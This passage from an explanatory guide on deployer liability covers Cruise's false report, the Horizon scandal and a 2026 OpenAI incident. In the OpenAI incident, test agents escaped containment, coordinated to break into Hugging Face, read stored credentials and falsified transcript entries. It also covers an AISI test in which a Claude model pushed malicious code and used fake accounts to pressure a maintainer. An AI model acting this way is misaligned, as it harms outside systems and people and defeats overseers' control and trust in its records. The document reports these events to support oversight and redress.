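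- The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxis to carry passengers, received the full video on 19 October.

Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's poor leadership, bad judgement and "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not find that the company had set out to deceive regulators. Federal prosecutors later judged Cruise's written report more harshly.

On 24 October, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the Public Utilities Commission suspended the company's permits to carry passengers in driverless cars. Cruise stopped its driverless operations across the country two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

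Cruise paid the Public Utilities Commission $112,500 and NHTSA $1.5 million. In November 2024 it entered a deferred prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors, who charged it with providing a false record to impede a federal investigation. The prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise met their conditions for three years. Cruise admitted submitting the false report, paid a $500,000 fine and agreed to improve its compliance and report to prosecutors every year.

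These penalties total about $2.1 million, less than the $8 million to $12 million the company reportedly paid to settle with the injured woman. Losing its permits and the trust of regulators hurt the company far more, because it could not operate without either. Some of that loss would probably have followed an honest report too, because the Department of Motor Vehicles also concluded that the cars were unsafe. General Motors gave other reasons, including competition, when it stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

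Cruise had a reasonable defense for the original collision, since another driver had caused the first impact. Telling regulators on 3 October about the dragging would have done the company almost no harm beyond what the video was bound to do anyway. Cruise faced a federal criminal charge because it left the dragging out, not because of the software error itself.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

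In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The tests were supposed to be isolated, but agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Because OpenAI was running the models for its own purposes as well as developing them, it had a deployer's responsibilities.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board they had created, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live machines and downloaded four private code collections. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customers' datasets,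 according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI's report gives this chronology of its response:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the security test but advise that stopping the test is unnecessary |
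| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service. They take it offline, preserve its storage and cancel the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
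| 19 July | Another alert arrives at 12.03 UTC. Responders begin stopping the tests at 17.37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

The decision to restart the tests on 7 July is the hardest to defend. On 27 June, staff could still have believed that the activity was confined to OpenAI's own systems. By 5 July they knew that agents had seized control of one of those systems, and a different team had already seen agents on the internet. The responders fixed the flaws they had found, but the agents used another one within a day. The leaders of the response had not realized that the agents were working together. Keeping the tests closed until someone combined the two teams' evidence would have delayed some research, a modest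 burden in Hand's terms.

OpenAI acknowledged that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Hindsight is a fair defence for failing to predict the particular break-in at Hugging Face, but a weaker one for the restart, because responders already had evidence of a serious loss of control.

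On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored passwords and keys, including some belonging to its own security monitoring tool. Nobody yet knew of the connection with Hugging Face, but staff would not have needed to know about it to follow a rule that required them to stop the tests first and investigate afterwards.

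Outside investigators confirmed much of what the agents did, but OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were outside their remit. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 complete transcripts. OpenAI could redact their report, although METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of its editing decisions.

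In about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, an agent had falsified entries, so that the command on record differed from the one it had run. Investigators who relied only on the agents' transcripts could have been misled. Network and server logs that the agents cannot alter provide a check on the transcripts. According to The Decoder, METR had already urged AI companies to record such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings.

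### The California Attorney General's suit

State officials began asking questions within weeks. Alabama issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and a coalition of 15 states demanded information. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

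The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law of public nuisance covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet. Neither claim is for negligence, but many of the allegations concern care. Bonta alleges that OpenAI:

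- tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight;
- removed safeguards that it applies to its public products;
- ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack;
- broke its own internal policies and put growth ahead of safety;
- misled customers and the public about how closely it controlled its tests;
- obstructed his investigation by withholding details of other incidents.

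The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", and no court has tested them yet. In its report, OpenAI confirms that the tests ran with reduced safeguards and that staff saw earlier signs of trouble, but it does not concede that it knew the environment was inadequate or that its public statements were misleading. The two sides also differ on how OpenAI discovered its part in the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own alert led its staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and they then contacted Hugging Face.

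Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The two counts may use different definitions or cover different dates, since OpenAI was still reviewing old records. A deployer can avoid such confusion by publishing its definition and the period covered with any figure.

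Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, restitution of any money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. He is also asking for civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation by each defendant. The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. Eighty losses of control would come to at most $200,000 per defendant. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) puts the alleged number of actions against Hugging Face at 17,600, which would come to up to $44 million per defendant. Counting misleading statements could produce a much larger sum. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties calculated by counting misleading marketing materials individually.

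Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the company also pointed to its published reports, its stronger safeguards and the organizations it had notified. The argument that the problem is widely shared resembles the defence of industry custom in *The T. J. Hooper*. It may show that containment is difficult, but it also makes an escape easier to foresee. The stronger safeguards and the notices came after the harm, so they are more relevant to what a court should order now than to whether OpenAI was careful in July.

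OpenAI's notices to other victims have drawn complaints too. *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, a Beijing News article (罗, 2026), reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the timing and manner of the company's notice "unacceptable". OpenAI had reported in September that an agent entered a system connected with the national health scheme in June. If OpenAI discovered the intrusion only while reviewing old records, it could not have warned Australia in June, but it could have told Australia the date it found out.

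### Pauses and a faster way to stop

OpenAI's stop procedure failed again on 20 September, when an agent in training gained limited internet access without permission. According to 罗, the monitoring introduced after July detected this within 15 minutes, but training did not stop automatically as planned. Staff were unsure whether to pause it and shut it down by hand only after about two and a half hours.

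OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that this was the second such pause in three months. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's safety standards.

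On 18 November, OpenAI published new safeguards for its models, from training to public release. It now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, and the job should stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A central system can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

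The time from the order to the halt is thirty-five seconds. In July and September, OpenAI lost hours before the order, while staff investigated an alert or disagreed about what to do. The automatic stop may therefore be the more valuable change, because it doesn't wait for staff to decide. But it depends on detection, and one of the company's monitoring systems had left out the training environment where the September incident took place. A deployer copying this design should also rehearse how to respond when the alert fails.

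In August, OpenAI also planned to define which kinds of behaviour require escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. These changes directly address the failures of June and July, when responders lacked information that another team had. The commitments are described only by OpenAI, and METR did not assess them.

### The AI Security Institute's test

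The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, had a similar incident in the same month. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

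In October 2026, the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which researchers replayed the scenario to test whether the model had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Telling the model that the target was real and unrelated to the test did not reduce how often it attacked. When researchers asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. A deployer therefore cannot assume that an agent that can explain what is wrong with an action will avoid it. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing the exercise.

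In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic is best placed to correct that defect in the model, but the institute deployed the model and chose to give it internet access without its usual safeguards in place. Using a simulated project on a closed network would have removed the risk to the maintainer, although the institute might have learned less about how the model behaves on the real internet.

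### American and European inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission is using the same power over unfair and deceptive practices that it used against Rite Aid, so it can compare a company's promises about its controls with its records.

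Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Whether those powers apply to a test is disputed. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules may not cover the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which was for internal research only.

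### Should research lower the care owed to outsiders?

The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It does cover testing in real-world conditions, which it defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape from a laboratory does not obviously fit that definition.

There are good reasons for some exemption. Researchers need to know what a model can do without its safeguards, since criminals may find ways to remove them. Requiring the full paperwork for a commercial product before every experiment would delay that work and burden universities and small companies most. People who use the finished product also benefit from the testing.

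These reasons support lighter rules on documentation and approval, but they give much less support to a lower duty towards Hugging Face or a software maintainer. Neither agreed to take part, and both suffer the same harm whether the agent is an experiment or a product. Bonta argues similarly in his complaint that the public should not have to pay for protection from "unsafe experiments".

The Hand formula suggests that a test without safeguards requires more containment than ordinary use. After the attack, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software used in its public product could make a model's attempts to compromise the test's infrastructure more than 100 times less frequent. If removing a safeguard makes an attack 100 times as likely and the possible harm stays the same, a precaution can cost up to 100 times as much and still be worth taking.

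In the English case *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), a virus had allegedly escaped from a research institute and infected cattle. The court accepted that the institute owed neighbouring cattle owners a duty of care, despite the value of its research. But two auctioneers who lost business because the local markets had closed could not recover damages, because their loss was purely financial. A company that spends money investigating an agent's intrusion might face the same obstacle unless it can show damage to its property or rely on another kind of claim.

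A sensible exemption would therefore cover work inside the laboratory and end where an agent can affect someone else's systems. Researchers could still remove a model's safeguards, but they would have to replace them with isolation, monitoring and a stop control they had already tested. If a question can be answered only on the open internet, they could ask the owners of the target systems for permission, as security testers already do.

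## Investigating when people dispute what the system says

A deployer may learn of a fault only because somebody disputes its system's output. The easiest response is to assume that the person is wrong. The Post Office assumed this of people who disputed the output of Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu built and ran for it. It did so from the first branch installations in 1999 until judges rejected the assumption twenty years later.

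### How Horizon could show missing cash

Most branches belong to subpostmasters, who run them as independent businesses under a contract with the Post Office. Horizon recorded each branch's sales, payments and cash deliveries, and calculated how much cash the branch should hold:

expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out

At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash. If there was less than Horizon's records showed, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster make good the shortfall. Horizon calculated the figure from its own records and could not detect the cash itself, so a shortfall caused by an error in those records looked the same as one caused by theft.

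One such error occurred in October 2015 in the Scottish village of Dalmellington. The subpostmaster took £8,000 to a smaller branch that she also served and scanned the barcode on the cash pouch. Horizon recorded the delivery but did not close the screen. When she pressed Enter again, it recorded the same £8,000 a second time.

| Times recorded | Cash Horizon expected | Cash delivered | Apparent shortfall |
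|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £8,000 | £8,000 | £0 |
| 2 | £16,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| 3 | £24,000 | £8,000 | £16,000 |
| 4 | £32,000 | £8,000 | £24,000 |

Her only mistake was pressing a key too often, but she appeared to be missing £24,000. Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 duplicated deliveries at 88 branches over five years. The Post Office or the branches had corrected 108 of them one at a time, which left the bug in place.

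An older bug, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could make Horizon count a transfer within a branch twice. A Fujitsu engineer wrote in 2006 that the bug "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks".

Subpostmasters could not register a dispute on Horizon itself and had to telephone a helpline. They also had to accept a balance before they could start the next accounting period. Some paid shortfalls from their savings. Others entered a false cash figure so they could open the next morning, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

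### The Horizon Issues judgment

In a case brought by 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, the High Court had to decide whether Horizon could have caused such shortfalls. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that it could and had done so many times. The Post Office had at first acknowledged three bugs. By the trial, both sides' experts agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. Fraser examined all 29 in a technical appendix and accepted most of them. He called the first version of Horizon, used until 2010, "not remotely robust". He found that its replacement was somewhat better but did not justify the Post Office's confidence, and that only the version introduced in 2017 was far more reliable.

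The Post Office had also told the public that nobody could alter branch accounts remotely. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that he and his colleagues had done so. A Fujitsu witness first disputed his testimony and later accepted it. Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that in the first version an inserted transaction could look as though someone in the branch had made it. A record of a transaction therefore did not prove that the subpostmaster had carried it out.

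The Post Office relied mainly on a statistical argument from its expert, Robert Worden. He calculated that bugs were very unlikely to explain the claimants' shortfalls, because Horizon had processed so many accounts and so few known errors had affected them. Fraser rejected the assumptions behind the calculation. Even with sound assumptions, a low overall error rate is weak evidence about the accounts that people dispute.

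Suppose that 14,000 branches each complete 12 monthly accounts a year, and that Horizon creates a false shortfall in only one account in 10,000. The number of false shortfalls is

14,000 × 12 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 17 a year

If ten subpostmasters a year steal from their branches, the Post Office will have 27 shortfalls to investigate, and Horizon will have caused 17 of them, or 63 per cent. The Post Office could therefore accuse more innocent people than guilty ones even though Horizon was right 99.99 per cent of the time.

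Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". In *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) concluded that a party should present a realistic case with carefully considered evidence. They were the claimants' barristers, so they had reason to welcome the judgment, but their advice is sound for any deployer tempted to defend its system before examining it.

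### *Hamilton* and the duty to disclose

The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions privately, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor in the same case. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it.

English prosecutors must pursue reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect, and disclose material that might undermine their case. The court found that the Post Office knew of serious questions about Horizon's reliability but failed to investigate or disclose them properly, and that it "steamrolled over any subpostmaster who sought to challenge its accuracy". In effect, it treated a shortfall shown by Horizon as a proven loss and left the defendant to explain it, much as Robodebt left people to disprove averaged income figures. Each conviction then made Horizon look more reliable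 in the next case.

Jo Hamilton, the lead appellant, ran a branch in a Hampshire village. A Post Office investigator reported finding no evidence of theft, but the Post Office charged her with theft. It dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay about £36,000.

The court quashed the convictions in 39 cases as an abuse of process, a doctrine that lets judges stop a prosecution if the defendant cannot have a fair trial or if prosecuting at all would be an affront to the public conscience. The Post Office accepted only the first ground in 35 of those cases, but the court held that both applied in all 39. It dismissed three other appeals because Horizon's figures had not been essential to those prosecutions. Parliament later quashed most of the remaining convictions by legislation.

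The Department for Work and Pensions, with the Post Office's support, also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department's review of these cases was moving slowly.

### The inquiry's first volume

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published Volume 1 of his report, which covers compensation and the effects on people, in July 2025. He found that senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the first version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found that some employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that the next version had created false gains and losses.

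About 1,000 people across the United Kingdom were convicted, and many others lost their businesses, savings or homes without going to court. Williams thought there was a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of Horizon. At least 59 had contemplated suicide, and ten of those had attempted it. Families suffered too, including children whose schoolmates called their parents thieves.

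As of July 2026, the inquiry had not published its remaining volumes, which are to cover how the prosecutions came about and what Fujitsu and the Post Office's leaders did. Findings that individual Fujitsu employees knew of bugs do not establish how far the company was to blame for the convictions. In 2013, for example, a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that a Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The engineer told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. Williams still has to assess both accounts.

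### The presumption that the computer was working

English law made it easier for the Post Office to rely on Horizon. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts presume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Formally, defendants only have to produce some evidence that the computer may have malfunctioned, and the prosecution must then prove that it was working. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that anyone without access to the system is unlikely to have such evidence. A subpostmaster could say that the cash had never been there, but Fujitsu held the error logs that might have supported her.

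Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require the prosecution to show that the computer had been working properly, as David Allen Green (2023) recounts in *Computer says guilty*. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on changing this in 1995. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office was among the prosecuting bodies that replied, and Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office argued for the change. The repeal of section 69 took effect in 2000, just as the Horizon prosecutions began.

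Restoring section 69 might achieve less than its supporters hope. Before the repeal, a prosecutor could often satisfy it with a certificate or with testimony from someone familiar with the computer, and the Post Office had many witnesses willing to vouch for Horizon. Proper disclosure of the known bugs would have helped defendants much more. But a prosecutor that has to show that the system is reliable must at least ask the supplier for the error logs, and would find it harder to avoid disclosing what it found.

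The government has been considering reform since it asked for evidence in January 2025. The Ministry of Justice worried that making prosecutors prove that every device worked correctly could slow cases, particularly frauds involving thousands of digital documents. One way to avoid this is to treat software that generates a conclusion, as Horizon did, differently from a phone that merely stores a text message.

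In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed reinstating section 69 in an amendment recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). A month later she replaced it with a narrower scheme that would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Conservative and Liberal Democrat spokespeople accepted the need for change. Parallel Parliament records that Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for subpostmasters, had left a meeting with the justice minister believing that she meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases.

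There has been little visible progress since then. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *20 March 2026 minutes* (2026) contain no item on computer evidence, and the chair expected a wider review of the criminal courts to occupy the committee for some months. The bill became the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026) in May. New rules could help by forcing prosecutors to explain earlier how a system works and what its known faults are. But unless the underlying law also changes, a defendant will still have to raise doubt about the system first. Arbuthnot also asked the minister to deal with civil cases, where most disputes with deployers are likely to end up.

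Other countries ask more of the party relying on the computer. According to a letter from the minister that Arbuthnot quoted, France requires digital evidence to be shown reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. In the United States, federal judges are considering a new Rule 707. The draft published in 2025 would require some machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony when no expert presents it. A committee reviewed the draft on 7 May 2026, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026).

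A deployer does not have to wait for any of this before investigating a dispute. The presumption lets a court assume that software worked correctly when the court has no evidence of a fault. It gives an organization no reason to assume the same of its own software when it could check the records.

### Keeping one record of disputes

Many subpostmasters testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having problems. Some of the staff who said so may have believed it. Complaints reached the helpline, Post Office investigators and Fujitsu's engineers separately, and no one had the job of comparing them.

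A deployer can avoid this by logging every dispute in one place, including those that a customer drops or settles by paying. Each entry should record what the system did, what the person says happened, the software version and any unusual circumstances. Engineers' fault reports should go in the same log. If the Dalmellington subpostmaster's call had been logged with reports of earlier duplicate deliveries, an investigator would have known within minutes that she was probably right.

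The organization should keep the log even when its contents are embarrassing. In July 2013 the Post Office began weekly calls to collect reports of Horizon problems, on the advice of Simon Clarke, the barrister who had raised concerns about the Fujitsu engineer. Within weeks Clarke heard of an instruction to shred the minutes and warned against it in writing. Records can also disappear through neglect. According to Westminster Brief, Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that when he first raised faults in Capture, the accounting software some branches used before Horizon, the Post Office held no information about it. Campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked. By the time he spoke, the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal.

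### Looking for patterns

Somebody then has to read the log as a whole. A simple method is to compare the number of disputes about one kind of action with the usual number. Suppose customers normally dispute two late fees a month, but dispute eight in the month after an update. If disputes arise independently at the old rate, eight or more would occur in only about 1 month in 900, so the update deserves investigation.

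A deployer that tracks 100 kinds of action will see an alarm like this by chance about once every nine months, which is a tolerable amount of wasted work. Missing a real fault is more serious. People often pay a small charge instead of disputing it, so a fault that takes £5 from thousands of customers may generate fewer complaints than one that takes £5,000 from three. It helps to search the accounts directly for the same error once one person has shown what it looks like, as Fujitsu did after Dalmellington.

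A sudden change in one person's record can also be informative. Pamela Stubbs ran her branch in Berkshire for many years without serious trouble, then had large shortfalls after moving into a temporary building. *Post Office Group Litigation*, an earlier High Court judgment by Fraser in the same case, describes her "numerous and concerted attempts" to work out how they had arisen. The Post Office called as witnesses none of the staff who had sought an explanation from Fujitsu. An investigator should ask why someone with a good record had apparently become careless or dishonest in the same week that her equipment moved, even though the move alone would not prove a technical fault.

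### Sharing the data and finding an independent investigator

A person who disputes a result needs to see the entries behind it, including times, amounts and any changes that staff made remotely. Subpostmasters could print some reports in the branch, but Fujitsu held the complete audit records, and its contract limited how many requests for them the Post Office could make each year without paying extra. A deployer should check for a clause like that before signing. The deployer may have to remove other customers' details or conceal security information, but it should still hand over the rest. Retrieving one customer's records is a small burden when the alternative is demanding thousands of pounds based on a total that nobody has examined.

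Whoever investigates should not be responsible for collecting the money or defending the system. The Post Office considered an independent review of Horizon as early as August 2010, when a manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report collecting the arguments for the system's reliability. Ismay warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any such review in court. He was right, but the duty to disclose was a reason to have the review.

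In 2012 the Post Office hired outside forensic accountants, Second Sight. Their interim report a year later found no system-wide fault so far, but it disclosed two bugs that had together affected 76 branches. As their questions became more critical, the Post Office limited the documents they could see, and it ended their work in March 2015. An independent investigator therefore needs guaranteed access to records and engineers, and terms that prevent the deployer from ending the investigation because it dislikes the direction. For a small dispute, such as one over a £50 fee, a trained employee from another department who has the authority to cancel the fee may be enough.

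An independent investigator must be willing to find against the customer as well as the organization. Some subpostmasters did steal, and the dismissed appeals in *Hamilton* show that a loss can be real even when the system is faulty.

### Suspending enforcement

While the investigation continues, the deployer should stop demanding the money, charging penalties, reporting the person to credit agencies or referring the case to the police. Suppose the disputed sum is the £24,000 at Dalmellington, the investigation takes three months and the money would earn 5 per cent a year. Waiting costs

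24,000 × 0.05 × 0.25 = £300

A small shopkeeper could lose her business over a wrongful demand for £24,000 before anyone corrects it, and a later refund may not bring the business back.

To keep people from disputing every debt just to delay paying, a deployer can set a deadline for the investigation and ask for a short explanation of what is wrong with the figure, so long as it doesn't demand proof that only its own records contain. It can also protect itself without punishing anyone. In case a branch really was losing cash, the Post Office could have sent someone to count it every evening while the branch stayed open. This would also have helped the investigation, because a count that matched the day's receipts while Horizon's balance fell would have pointed to a software fault.

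### What changes when the system is an agent

Because agents vary from one run to the next, their mistakes are harder to reproduce than most of Horizon's. Suppose a customer complains that an agent cancelled her insurance without being asked, and the deployer repeats her conversation 20 times without a cancellation. If the agent makes this mistake once in 200 conversations, the probability of 20 clean repeats is

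(1 − 0.005)²⁰ ≈ 0.90

If an agent makes a particular error one time in ten, a deployer who repeats the customer's request once will fail to reproduce the error nine times out of ten, even when the customer is right. Failure to reproduce an error is therefore very weak evidence that it did not happen.

The original record matters much more in a dispute. Besides what a deployer would save after any incident, it should include the customer's exact words, the documents the agent retrieved and the reply to each command. If a customer disputes a cancellation, the insurance company also needs the policy database's own log, because the agent's transcript may be false, as some agent transcripts at OpenAI were. If the database shows a cancellation and the conversation contains no request for one, that settles the dispute, whatever caused the agent's mistake.

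An agent asked why it acted will nearly always give a fluent answer, but that answer may not describe what led to the action. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice with reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a simpler mismatch when they examined a model's internal calculations as it added 36 and 59. The model worked out the approximate total and the last digit along separate paths, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

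Those were older models, and current ones may describe themselves more accurately. But a model still writes an after-the-fact explanation from the record available to it, much as an outsider might. The explanation can be right and can suggest where to look, but Replit's agent was wrong even about whether SaaStr could recover its data.

Investigators can test an agent's explanation by changing the supposed cause and rerunning the case. Suppose an agent refused a refund and said the receipt was unreadable. When investigators run the original file 200 times, the agent refuses 62 times. With a clear receipt, it still refuses 60 times out of 200, so the receipt probably had little to do with the refusal. They then restore the original receipt and remove a sentence in which the customer mentioned a previous complaint. If refusals fall to 4, that sentence is a much more likely cause. These tests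 require the same version of the model, and suppliers retire old versions, so the deployer should arrange to keep access for at least as long as customers can complain.

Using a second agent to read complaints could make investigating them cheaper. But if it ran on the same model as the first, it would be a poor choice as the only investigator, because it might misread a receipt in the same way.

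Agents also make the English presumption harder to apply. Horizon was clearly not working properly when it counted £8,000 four times, but an agent known to make a mistake in one conversation in 200 may have been working exactly as its developer expected when it cancelled the insurance. Presuming that it was "operating correctly" therefore does not establish whether the customer asked for the cancellation. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, were concerned that defendants will find it especially hard to challenge opaque systems that learn. Baroness Kidron asked the justice minister in March how someone harmed by a glitch could make a case "without having proper access to the system". For an agent, access would have to mean the logs of the disputed conversation and a chance to run it again, because the software's general record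 of success does not show what it did that time.

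## Correcting errors and compensating people

Suppose an insurance company finds that its agent cancelled a customer's policy without her request. Reinstating the policy resolves her complaint, but the company still has to fix the fault, find everyone else the fault affected, reverse the effects on them, and pay for any further loss. The Post Office and Australia's Department of Human Services both dealt with individual errors but left the cause in place.

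### The four tasks

The company can stop the harm the same day by withdrawing the agent's permission to cancel policies. Finding out why it cancelled them and testing a fix can take longer.

To find the other customers, the company can search for cancellations with no request in the conversation. Suppose the agent made 40,000 cancellations and the search picks out 400. It will miss customers who mentioned cancelling and then decided against it. If staff read a random 1,000 of the remaining 39,600 conversations and find ten more wrongful cancellations, the search has probably missed about

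39,600 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 396

In that case it found only half of them, and the company needs a better search before it tells anyone that it has finished.

Reversing the effects means reinstating each policy from the day it ended, returning any fees, and correcting what the company told others, such as a mortgage lender. Some losses will remain. A customer whose kitchen flooded while she was uninsured can now claim for the repairs, but she may have borrowed at high interest to pay for them. Lawyers call this consequential loss, and it is the hardest part to put right because it differs from person to person and rarely appears in the company's records.

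### Three cases compared

| Case | People affected | Amount | First warning to payment | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | About 1,000 people convicted; more than 14,600 shortfall claims | £1,666 million by 31 July 2026 | About 20 years, from disputes in 1999 to a court settlement in December 2019 | The Post Office and government, advised or reviewed by independent panels |
| Robodebt | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | About A$751 million to refund, A$112 million from the 2021 settlement and A$475 million from the new one | Almost six years, from legal doubts in late 2014 to refunds in July 2020 | The government for refunds; negotiated settlements that a court approved |
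| TSB | Many of its 5.2 million customers; 225,492 complaints | £32.7 million | About a year, from an audit warning in August 2017 to payments in 2018 | TSB, with a free appeal to the Financial Ombudsman Service |

TSB's redress comes to about £145 per complaint, although not every complaint led to a payment. The bank was better placed to compensate people because it could not deny that its service had failed, it knew who its customers were, and an ombudsman could overrule it. Most of its customers had suffered much less than a subpostmaster with a criminal record, so the totals are a poor measure of which organization was more generous.

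### Robodebt's refunds and two settlements

Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people. Refunding the money reversed the direct effect, but it did not compensate people for credit card interest or years of worry.

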